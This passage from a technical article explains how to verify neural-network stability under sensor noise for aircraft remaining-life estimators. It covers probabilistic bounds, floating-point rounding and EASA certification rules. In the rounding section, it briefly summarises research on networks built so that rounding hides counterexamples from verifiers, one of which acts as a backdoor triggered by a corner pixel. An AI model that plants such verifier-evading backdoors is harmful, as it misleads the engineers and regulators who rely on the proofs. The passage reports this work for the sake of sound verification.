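Noise makes a new window less likely to fall inside a box. If a sensor's error never exceeds e, two recordings of the same machine state can differ by up to 2e in any reading, because one may be too high and the other too low. A box that extends e to either side of the first recording may therefore miss the second. For a proof at a test window to cover later recordings of the same state, the box has to extend 2e to either side. If the errors are instead independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the second recording lies within 3σ of the first in all 160 readings only 0.4% of the time. Engineers can check the coverage by counting how many new windows fall inside a certified box.

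Both aircraft studies prove stability at test points instead of proving the global requirement. Ducoffe and colleagues consider their 1,000 points representative of the operating domain, but acknowledge in a footnote that checking these points does not prove stability over a continuous input domain.

Results from a sample of windows are easiest to defend as an estimate of how often the network is stable. If the network were unstable on 0.3% of windows in service, 1,000 independent draws would miss all of them with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A thousand proofs without a failure are therefore good evidence that the network is stable on at least 99.7% of similar windows. A similar calculation puts the share for the Airbus model trained for 500 epochs at 55%, give or take 3 percentage points. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million independent windows,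 and overlapping windows from one recording are not independent.

The estimate also applies only while new windows resemble the sample. Singh and colleagues describe a development process in which a monitor checks for shifts in the inputs while the model is in use, and experts write new specifications for the windows it reports.

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, argue that a data set cannot provide a deterministic guarantee because it cannot contain every possible input. They also reject verifying each input as it arrives, because this takes too long for most practical systems and cannot cover future inputs. Speed matters less for a maintenance tool on the ground. Computing linear bounds took about 3 milliseconds per point on the Airbus models, so software could check each new window and attach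 a warning to any estimate it cannot certify.

### Proofs for every input

A global proof has no fixed test window. For a stated input domain X and a largest sensor error e, it establishes that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for all x and x′ in X whose readings differ by at most e.

A Lipschitz constant K provides such a proof with δ = Ke. For the two-sensor network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), multiplying the layer norms gave K = 4, but the true constant is 2. Depending on which ReLUs are active, the output is x₁ + x₂, 2x₂, x₂ − x₁ or 0, and the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most 2 in each case. A straight line from x to x′ passes through these cases in turn, so the output never changes by more than twice the largest change in a reading. An error of 0.2 therefore changes the output by at most 0.4.

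A large network has too many linear pieces to list, so a verifier can instead analyse two copies of it, one with input x and one with input x′. Bounding the copies separately is useless, because with readings from 0 to 2, each copy of the example network can output anything from 0 to 4, and the verifier can prove only that the outputs differ by at most 4.

The verifier therefore has to track the difference between the copies at every neuron. Let e₁ and e₂ be the differences between their readings, each between −0.2 and 0.2. The inputs of the left-hand ReLU differ by e₁ + e₂ and those of the right-hand ReLU by e₁ − e₂. If the inputs of a ReLU differ by d, its outputs differ by some amount between 0 and d. Here |d| is at most 0.4, so that amount is always within 0.2 of d/2. The difference between the two final outputs is then

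(e₁ + e₂)/2 − (e₁ − e₂)/2 = e₂,

give or take 0.2 for each ReLU. It cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, whatever the readings are.

| Method | Certified change for an error of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Two copies bounded separately, readings from 0 to 2 | 4 |
| Product of layer norms | 0.8 |
| Two copies with differences tracked | 0.6 |
| True maximum | 0.4 |

Wang and colleagues use linear relations of this kind. In their two-input example, the output can change by at most 0.2. Linear programming bounded this change at 2.85 when they linked the copies only at the input, and at 0.275 when they linked them at every neuron. They report certifying networks with more than 5,000 neurons in 5 hours, while exact methods could not handle more than 64 neurons in a day.

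*A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (2022) gives an example of how tight such limits are. For one output of a digit classifier with 1,416 neurons, its tool, GROCET, took 0.3 hours to certify that the output could change by at most 0.446. Gradient attacks across the data set found a change of 0.347, so the true maximum lies between 0.347 and 0.446. An earlier method based on the linked copies took 4.8 hours and gave a looser limit of 0.578.

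Zonotopes can also track these differences. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses one zonotope for each copy and another for the difference between them. It verifies classifiers with layers of up to 500 ReLUs and up to 561 inputs. A classifier cannot give the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs, because some pairs lie on opposite sides of a class boundary. The paper therefore requires agreement only where the network's confidence is high for both inputs. A regression network needs no such exception, since its output can change gradually everywhere.

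The Airbus models, with 330 ReLUs and 216 inputs, are of a similar size, but a global bound may still be too loose for their tolerance. The steepest part of the network determines the bound, even if no real window comes near it. A relative tolerance makes the proof harder, because the permitted change shrinks with the output while Ke stays the same. Engineers can make a global proof easier by constraining the input domain, such as by limiting how fast a temperature can change between time steps. The proof then covers only windows that obey those constraints.

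### When the noise can leave the box

If the errors are independent and Gaussian, a box of 3σ on either side holds all 160 readings only about 65% of the time. Raising this to 99.9% takes about 4.5σ.

Let q be the probability that the errors stay inside the box, and suppose a tool has proved stability around the noise-free window x. The output can then change by more than δ only if at least one error leaves its interval. Therefore

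P(|f(x′) − f(x)| > δ) ≤ 1 − q.

A proof for a 3σ box shows that the probability of a violation is at most 35%, and a proof for a 4.5σ box lowers that bound to 0.1%.

The actual probability may be much lower, because many windows outside the box still keep the output within the tolerance. In the two-sensor network, suppose each error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.5. The largest box for which the network is stable at (1, 1) allows errors of up to 0.25. The errors fall outside this box 2.5% of the time, but the output exceeds the tolerance only about 0.6% of the time.

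Correlation between the errors has little effect on q if the box is wide. The sum of the readings' probabilities of leaving their intervals is an upper limit on 1 − q, whether or not the errors are independent. At 4.5σ this limit is 0.11%, almost the same as for independent errors. At 3σ it is 43%, so q could be as low as 57%, though it would be 99.7% if all 160 readings shared a single error.

Drift does far more damage. Suppose one sensor's offset has grown while the other seven sensors still work as before. For a 4.5σ box around the drift-free window, the probabilities are:

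| Offset of the drifting sensor | Chance that all 160 readings stay in the box |
|---|---|
| none | 99.9% |
| 2σ | 88% |
| 3σ | 25% |
| 4σ | 0.06% |

An offset of 3σ still leaves a margin of 1.5σ, but all 20 of that sensor's readings have to stay within it. To keep the guarantee, the engineer must widen the interval by the largest drift expected between two calibrations.

All of these numbers also assume Gaussian noise. An engineer who knows only the mean and standard deviation can use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that an error exceeds kσ by 1/k². The probability that at least one of 160 readings has such an error is then at most 160/k², so a 99.9% guarantee would take intervals of 400σ instead of 4.5σ.

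### Calculating the probability directly

Probabilistic verification bounds how often the output stays within its tolerance, given a distribution for the noise. One way to do this is to split the box into pieces and add up their probabilities. The two-sensor network is an example, with errors spread evenly over ±0.2 and a tolerance of 0.3. Near (1, 1), its output never falls when a reading rises, so the lowest and highest corners of any square give the smallest and largest outputs in that square. If the box is divided into 64 equal squares, every output is within the tolerance in 53 of them, practically every output breaks it in 9, and the other 2 contain some of each. The probability of staying within the tolerance is between 53/64 and 55/64, or about 83% to 86%. Splitting the two mixed squares further would narrow this range.

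Recent methods differ mainly in where they split the input space. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses branch and bound to compute lower and upper limits on such probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to locate the edge of the safe region, then divides the input space with regression trees. Splitting becomes impractical if all 160 readings vary, for the same reason as in ordinary verification. Singh and colleagues note that tools carrying probability distributions through a network do not scale as well as those carrying sets.

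*ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a probabilistic star set, or ProbStar, as a star set whose coefficients α follow a multivariate normal distribution and satisfy linear constraints. After exact star-set analysis has split the input, the probability of a violation is the total probability of the parts that break the tolerance. This calculation gives the 0.6% in the two-sensor example. It can include correlated errors, but someone has to supply the covariance matrix, which contains 12,880 separate numbers for 160 readings.

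Randomised smoothing works differently, because it changes the model. It adds artificial Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the input many times and averages the outputs:

g(x) = the mean of f(x + noise).

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, prove limits on how far g can move when any real error changes the input. If C is the variance of f's output under the artificial noise, g stays within δ of g(x) for every error vector shorter than

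R = s·√(ln(1 + δ²/C)).

The length of an error vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the simple network y = x₁ + x₂ with s = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, C is 0.08 and R is 0.21. Zhang and Frank obtain a larger radius by also using the gradient of g. If G is the length of that gradient, an error of length R changes g by at most

R·G + √(C − s²G²)·√(exp(R²/s²) − 1 − R²/s²).

For y = x₁ + x₂, the second term is zero and the radius rises to 0.28, which is the true limit and just reaches the corners of the ±0.2 box.

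The method treats f as a black box, so it also works for networks that are too large for abstract interpretation. But the certificate applies to g, which can differ from f even without sensor noise. At (1, 1), smoothing with s = 0.2 lowers the two-sensor network's output from 2 to about 1.89. The values of C and G come from samples, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Software usually cannot compute g exactly and instead uses an average over a finite number of runs (*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, 2026). For a sensor window, the error allowed in each reading can also be much smaller than R. If all 160 readings are wrong by the same amount, that amount can be at most R/12.6.

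When engineers know the noise distribution only roughly, they can use a *p-box*, which gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that an error is below any given value. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) gives the example of a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance are known only as intervals. Its method divides the uncertain distribution into sets with assigned probabilities and propagates these sets through the network as zonotopes, which gives a guaranteed range for the probability that a property holds.

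Even a small uncertainty about the noise distribution can weaken the guarantee considerably. Suppose each sensor's mean error may be up to 0.5σ from zero and its standard deviation may be anywhere from σ to 1.2σ. In the worst case, each reading has a 0.045% chance of leaving its 4.5σ interval. The chance that at least one of the 160 readings does so, which puts the input outside the box, is then at most 7%, whatever their correlation. The guarantee therefore falls from 99.9% to 93%.

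*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) extends this approach to errors with uncertain correlation. A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from their individual distributions, and an imprecise copula gives limits on that dependence. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) reports that the earlier p-box method's guaranteed bounds are conservative, and proposes using samples instead.

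### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way. In the fuel-injection study, the worst noise in the box did far more harm than random noise. An engineer could reasonably object that a network should not fail verification because of a noise pattern that may never occur.

How strong this objection is depends on the correlation between the errors. Suppose the output is the sum of the 160 readings, and each error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The output then changes by less than the following amounts 99.9% of the time:

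| Errors | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| Independent in every reading | 42σ |
| One shared error per sensor, independent between sensors | 186σ |
| One shared error for all readings | 526σ |
| Certified limit for the 4.5σ box | 720σ |

The certified limit is 17 times too high when errors are independent, but only 1.4 times too high when all the readings err together. Assuming independence is risky because a calibration offset affects every reading from a sensor in the same direction, and a fault in a shared power supply can do the same to several sensors.

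Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues make the same point about probabilistic verification in general. They argue that a single precise model can create false confidence, because engineers rarely know the input distributions precisely and assumptions about dependence may be unjustified. If the noise model is wrong, a calculated violation rate of one in a million may be wrong too.

Worst-case verification still requires the engineer to know that the sensor errors stay inside the box. The 400σ interval from Chebyshev's inequality is far too wide to be useful, but a hard limit might come from a calibration test, a manufacturer's guarantee or software that rejects outliers. If such a limit exists and the network passes, a box proof is preferable to a probabilistic analysis because it needs no assumptions about correlation. A probabilistic analysis is worthwhile if the network fails only for extreme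 combinations of errors and engineers have measured the errors of the installed sensors, including how they vary together.

### From stability to correctness

A stability proof limits the error under noise to the error without noise plus the tolerance, so a stable estimate can still be wrong even if the noise model is perfect. Suppose the network estimates 58 cycles at a test window x where the true RUL is 50, and noise can change the estimate by at most 5 cycles. The error under noise is then at most 13 cycles. Calculating this bound requires the true RUL at x, which engineers know for test data but not for a new window in service. The bound also holds only if the noisy window x′ has the same true RUL as x, so x′ has to be another possible reading of the same machine state.

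A box can also contain windows from machines in different states. Suppose a test set includes two windows, x₁ and x₂, whose true RULs are 80 and 40 cycles, and x₂ lies in the box around x₁. If the network is stable at x₁ with a tolerance of 5, its two estimates differ by at most 5. The true values differ by 40, so the two errors add up to at least 35 cycles, and at least one estimate is off by 17.5 or more. No training method can make the network both stable at x₁ and accurate at both windows. Engineers should search the test data for nearby windows with very different true values before attributing a failed stability check to the network. If they find any, they need better sensors, a longer window or a wider tolerance.

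The Collins Aerospace method, which bounds the error itself region by region, is meant for networks with few inputs. Where the solver cannot prove the error limit, engineers sample or generate more data and divide the region further (Clavière, *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, 2025). Dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 100,000 regions for five inputs, but 10¹⁶⁰ for a window of 160 readings.

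For a RUL network, the error without noise therefore has to be measured on test data. Suppose the network is within 10 cycles of the true value at 90% of the test windows, and provably stable with a tolerance of 5 cycles at 90% of them. Even if the two properties fail at different windows, both hold for at least 80% of the windows. At those windows, the error is at most 15 cycles for every noise pattern in the box.

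## Does the proof hold for the software that runs?

The proofs described so far treat a network as an exact function f of real numbers. The deployed program rounds to a limited number of digits after almost every operation, so its output differs slightly from f(x). It may also scale and filter the readings before the network receives them. A proof about f covers this program only if someone bounds these differences or includes them in the proof.

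### Rounding and the order of a sum

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps only three significant decimal digits, it rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Computers mostly use binary floating-point numbers. The 16-bit format keeps about 3 decimal digits, the 32-bit format about 7 and the 64-bit format about 16. In the 64-bit format, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 gives 2020, an extreme example from *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021). Floating-point numbers also have a largest value, and the rounding error becomes infinite when a result exceeds it (*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, 2025).

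A network file specifies which products to add but not their order, which depends on the library and the hardware. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing a convolutional layer in PyTorch, a common machine learning library, and found that they usually gave slightly different outputs for the same image.

Such differences matter when a proof has no margin. For δ = 0.4, the two-sensor network's output reaches its limit of 2.4 at the input (1.2, 1.2). The 32-bit format stores 1.2 as about 1.20000005, so the program returns about 2.4000001, which is above the limit.

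### False proofs caused by rounding

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programs, on small classifiers of digits and colour photographs. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it stable. They then took the most harmful input in the box and added random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to try to make rounding errors change the class. This worked in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of which used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors.

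Jia and Rinard chose these images to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 is not an error rate for ordinary inputs. CROWN's linear bounds were too loose to prove any of the dimmed digit images stable, so it produced no false proofs for them. But it did produce false proofs when Jia and Rinard designed the network's weights themselves.

Zombori and colleagues also designed a network in which one neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it and then adds 1. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1, but MIPVerify's solver may add it earlier and get 0. With each of three solvers, MIPVerify missed the resulting counterexamples at all 8,500 settings tried. An attacker could use the network as a backdoor and trigger it by brightening one corner pixel. Adding a tiny random change to the weights defeats this attack, though Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

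*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues more generally that a verifier can correctly bound the exact output f(x′) and still not bound the number that the deployed program returns. The paper constructs networks whose behaviour depends on the target machine's numerical precision or order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier it tested.

The evidence is more reassuring for networks that nobody has tampered with. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that computes in exact fractions and assumes the network does too. Murray found false certificates on three ordinarily scaled image classifiers, but only for input changes of about 10⁻⁶ or less. He searched at the noise levels normally used for these classifiers and found none.

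He then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search now found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. An engineer could accidentally create a milder version of this problem by giving a network large unscaled readings that it has to subtract from one another.

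### Leaving a margin for rounding

A proof can tolerate rounding if it has enough slack. Write f̂ for the function that the deployed program computes, and suppose that

|f̂(x′) − f(x′)| ≤ E for every x′ in the box B.

If a verifier has proved that f(x′) lies in [l, u], then f̂(x′) lies in [l − E, u + E]. The engineer can find the program's normal output f̂(x) by running it. The deployed program is therefore stable if

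l − E ≥ f̂(x) − δ and u + E ≤ f̂(x) + δ.

Sometimes the verifier reports only that f changes by at most δ′. The exact output f(x) may itself differ from f̂(x) by E, so rounding enters twice:

|f̂(x′) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f̂(x′) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ δ′ + 2E.

In that case the verifier has to prove the tolerance δ − 2E. For the two-sensor network, splitting the undecided neuron gave the exact range [1.6, 2.4]. With δ = 0.5 the permitted range is [1.5, 2.5], which leaves a margin of 0.1 on each side, so the requirement still holds for any E up to 0.05.

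E has to be a proved bound. Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger box and hoping the extra margin covers the rounding error, because nothing guarantees that it does.

Murray shows how to compute such a bound for classifiers, and the same method works for a regression output. Let r be the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. If a neuron adds n products whose absolute values sum to S, the rounding error is at most

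((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)·S,

whatever the order of the additions. This leaves out a negligible term for numbers very close to zero, and a separate check has to rule out results too large for the format. The next layer passes on the earlier error, multiplied by at most its largest row sum of absolute weights, and adds rounding of its own. ReLUs add none.

Suppose a network has three layers, each neuron has 100 inputs, the absolute weights in every row sum to 2, and no scaled reading exceeds 5 in size. Without added constants, the bounds are:

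| After layer | Largest exact value | Rounding error, 32-bit | Rounding error, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00006 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0002 | 2.1 |
| 3 (output) | 40 | 0.0007 | 6.3 |

If the model predicts RUL with a tolerance of 10 cycles, the 32-bit error is harmless, but the 16-bit bound takes up more than half of the tolerance. The actual 16-bit error is probably much smaller, since rounding errors partly cancel, but the proof has to allow for the worst case. Murray's method could not certify any input in the 16-bit format.

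In the 32-bit format, the price varied widely between his classifiers:

| Share of test inputs certified | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in the 64-bit format and used the measured activations in place of part of the worst-case calculation. This tightens the bound E and keeps it sound.

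CIFAR-10 lost the most because its inputs are large compared with the noise. Its input vectors are on average about 207 times as long as the largest permitted change. A handwritten-character classifier with the same architecture has a ratio of 35 and lost only 1.2 percentage points. If every reading in a sensor window may vary by 5%, the ratio is 20, so rounding in the 32-bit format should have little effect. For noise of 0.1%, the ratio is 1,000, and the margin is worth calculating.

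### Making the verifier's arithmetic match

The verifier also rounds its own results. An abstract interpreter can account for this error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, as DeepZ and DeepPoly do. The same technique can cover rounding in the deployed network, but only for particular ways of computing the network's output. Jia and Rinard point out that a faster convolution method or a chip with lower precision may invalidate the guarantee, and they ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

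Outward rounding can also make the bounds much looser. Murray tested GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on five image classifiers. In 32-bit mode, it certified almost nothing on four of them. In 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding did not change its results. Running the analysis in 64-bit arithmetic therefore helps even if the network uses 32-bit numbers, with the network's rounding error added separately.

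A solver that uses exact fractions removes rounding from the verifier but not from the deployed network. The solver's verdict would apply directly only to a program that also computes in exact fractions, which common machine learning libraries don't support.

Quantisation replaces a network's weights and activations with small integers, which computers add exactly in any order as long as the total fits in the integer type. For example, a sum of 510 products of 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most about 8.4 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than 2 billion. The network still rounds when it rescales a sum for the next layer, but it follows a fixed rule that a verifier can model. Jia and Rinard describe a related method for floating-point hardware. If every exact result is a multiple of some step, and the numerical error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest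 multiple recovers the exact result on any machine.

The proof must be about the quantised network, because quantisation changes the function. Suppose the two-sensor network rounds its readings to multiples of 0.25. A reading of 0.8 becomes 0.75 and 1.2 becomes 1.25, so y ranges from 1.5 to 2.5. The original network is stable for δ = 0.4, but the quantised one is stable only if δ is at least 0.5. Quantised networks can also be hard to verify. The traffic-sign networks for which no VNN-COMP tool found a proof are an extreme case of quantisation.

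### Mistakes in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and may contain ordinary bugs. Jia and Rinard cite reports that both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong answers on large benchmarks. Running the network on the claimed counterexample easily exposes a wrong "violated" result, but a wrong "proved" result comes with no counterexample to run and can go unnoticed for years.

With VNN-COMP's 150-point penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which is right. If no tool finds one, Ladner and colleagues accept the proof. A false proof can therefore earn full points, and this check can neither confirm nor refute ACT's 200 unexplained proofs on the vision transformers.

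Some benchmarks have known answers for this reason. SoundnessBench includes properties with hidden counterexamples, so a tool that reports one of these properties as proved has made an error. The networks that encode 3-SAT problems come from 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without one. Developers can also test their own tools by running the network on sampled inputs and checking that every neuron stays within its computed bounds, as ACT does. A value outside its bounds reveals an error, but finding no such value does not prove that the tool is free of errors.

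Rounding complicates even the check of a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the specification by a small amount. This enlarged the box, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers checked inputs without any tolerance and recomputed every output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that runs networks stored in a common file format. They sorted the results as follows:

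| Submitted input | Recomputed output | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| inside the box | breaks the limit | correct; refutes any tool that claimed a proof |
| inside the box | misses the limit by at most 10⁻⁴ | full points, but refutes no other tool |
| outside the box, even slightly | any | not accepted |

For δ = 0.4, the two-sensor network outputs 2.39996 on the reading (1.19998, 1.19998), just below the limit of 2.4. A tool that submitted this reading as a counterexample would receive 10 points, the same as a tool that correctly proved the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that a borderline case may have a different result on another runtime. An engineer should therefore rerun borderline counterexamples on the hardware that will run the network.

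A verifier can make its proofs easier to trust by recording the steps for a smaller program to check. To prove y ≥ 1.4 for the two-sensor network, the verifier needs to record only the upper line a₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.2 and the resulting bound y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.2. The checker confirms that the line lies on or above the ReLU at z₂ = −0.4, 0 and 0.4, repeats the substitution in exact fractions and evaluates the bound at (0.8, 0.8). The check does not depend on how the verifier found the line. For branch and bound, the checker would also have to confirm that the cases cover the whole box.

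Another approach is to prove the method itself correct. Murray checked his theorems with Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The certifier he ran is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which Rocq did not check. He tested part of it against an existing verified certifier and audited the rest, but it could still contain a programming error.

### The code around the network

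The proof also has to cover the preprocessing h, which includes the range checks and substitutes discussed earlier. The simplest solution is to put h into the network file. For example, scaling a temperature with mean 600 and standard deviation 5 computes 0.2x − 120, which is an ordinary affine layer. Many filters are weighted sums, so they can also be written as affine layers.

Including the filter in the verification often gives tighter bounds than starting from a box, which gives each filter output a separate interval. Suppose a filter averages three consecutive readings, each with an error of up to 0.2. Two neighbouring averages share two readings, so their errors can differ by at most (0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. Separate intervals would allow a difference of up to 0.4.

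If a feature is too complicated to include in the verification, the engineer can bound it separately and give the verifier the resulting interval. For example, the root mean square of a vibration signal changes by at most e when every sample changes by at most e. The proof then covers the network for every value in that interval.

Several VNN-COMP benchmarks already include surrounding functions in the network file. The power-grid benchmark adds the equations that measure constraint violations, including sines and cosines, and a benchmark of safety certificates adds the controller and a model of the system it controls. But a database benchmark shows how the verified network can differ from the deployed one. The original design uses a tree of small networks and chooses between them during operation. Many tools can't handle this choice, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network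 instead, and a proof for that network does not cover the tree.

It can also matter where the code converts a reading to the 16-bit format. Between 512 and 1,024, this format can represent only multiples of 0.5. If software converts a temperature near 600 degrees before scaling it, rounding may add an error of up to 0.25 degrees, or 0.05 at the network's input. That is a quarter of the ±0.2 change caused by the one-degree sensor error. Converting after scaling keeps the rounding error at the input below 0.001 for ordinary readings.

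Finally, the compiler turns source code into the instructions that the processor executes. Urban and Miné explain that a proof about avionics source code does not count for the compiled program unless compilation is also certified. Developers can use CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and Fluctuat, an abstract interpreter that bounds rounding errors in C code. Machine learning libraries come with no comparable guarantee. Murray ran his networks with simple step-by-step code because the 32-bit version of TensorFlow, another common library, replaces very small numbers with zero, which his main theorem does not allow.

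## What part do certified bounds play in approving aircraft systems?

Before an aviation authority approves software, it wants evidence that the software does what its requirements describe and nothing else. It is hard to show that a neural network has no unintended behavior, so aircraft manufacturers and regulators have driven much of the work on certified bounds. Europe's rules for machine learning in aircraft are still in draft. A certified bound would be only one part of the evidence for an approval.

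### Why tests are not enough

Developers of conventional avionics trace the code to requirements and measure how much of it their tests exercise, because code that no test reaches may do something unintended. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this measure is of little use for a neural network, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100% coverage. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) adds that measuring coverage also cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient training data.

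For example, running the two-sensor network once at (1, 1) executes all of its code, but the retraining example showed that this test can miss a changed weight that lowers the output at other readings. More tests might find the change, but they would still check only some of the possible inputs.

### EASA's objectives

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work in a team with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but companies can use it to prepare for approval.

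Several objectives concern stability or robustness. They refer to the operational design domain (the range of conditions for which engineers design the system) and the inference model (the version of the network that runs on the target hardware). The last column shows how *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) rates formal methods. The report comes from a research project that EASA commissioned from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis.

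| Objective | What the applicant has to examine | Are formal methods suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11, stability of the learning algorithm | effects of changed training data, wrong labels or random starting weights | no, the training algorithm is probably too large |
| LM-12, stability of the trained model | effects of input fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain | yes |
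| LM-13, robustness of the trained model | behaviour in adverse conditions, including inputs outside the domain and adversarial inputs | in combination with statistical methods |
| IMP-09, stability of the inference model | the same fluctuations as for LM-12 | yes |

Certified bounds for sensor noise best fit LM-12, EASA's stability objective. Bounds for a dead sensor are probably closer to LM-13, the robustness objective, because EASA uses "robustness" for adverse inputs and "stability" for ordinary ones. LM-12 applies to the whole domain, so local proofs at test points can meet only part of it.

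EASA mentions formal methods under LM-13 as a promising form of evidence, though one that currently seems limited to local evaluations. It suggests using optimisation solvers to find adversarial inputs and adding these to the training data, which would improve the network even where the solver proves nothing.

Formal methods also appear under IMP-06, which requires applicants to check that converting or optimising the trained network for its target hardware has not harmed its properties. EASA expects this check to need specific verification methods, such as formal ones. An engineer who has proved that the trained network is stable could repeat the proof for the converted one to catch changes such as those caused by quantisation.

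### ForMuLA, MLEAP and the ISO/IEC vocabulary

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied the use of formal methods for machine learning in their ForMuLA report of April 2023. EASA's summary concludes that these methods can help assess a trained model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Collins demonstrated this on its bearing estimator and used statistical methods to check the quality of the data. EASA's announcement also lists the stability of the learning algorithm among the objectives that the project addressed, but Galibert and colleagues consider formal methods unsuitable for it. A proof of that stability would have to cover every network that training on slightly different data could produce, whereas output bounds are computed for one network with fixed weights.

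ForMuLA identifies scalability as the main obstacle, especially for models with many inputs. Tools have improved since then, and several now solve the public bearing benchmark completely, but that benchmark does not test noise on the whole sensor window.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard on how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Galibert and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC standards on AI use "robustness" for both of the concepts that EASA calls stability and robustness, because the standards require performance to hold under any condition, ordinary or adverse. The property |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ is therefore a stability property for EASA and a robustness property for ISO/IEC. A company that works with both should write out the formula to avoid confusion.

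Galibert and colleagues describe three kinds of property that an engineer can check: stability (how far the inputs can move before the output changes too much), reachability (which outputs are possible) and relevance (how the inputs explain an output). They list solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking as formal approaches, and recommend combining them with statistical and empirical methods. Formal methods cover every point in a region, but the region is usually small, whereas sampling can span the whole domain with gaps between its points.

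### Where the rules stand in 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The rules respond to the EU AI Act and contain detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

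In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that the European and American authorities will both adopt it, as they did with the existing standard for avionics software. In August 2025, the standards bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

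Development assurance levels in aviation range from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through D, for those whose failure would have minor effects, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. The first version of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also intends to exclude applications with machine learning components at level A or B at first.

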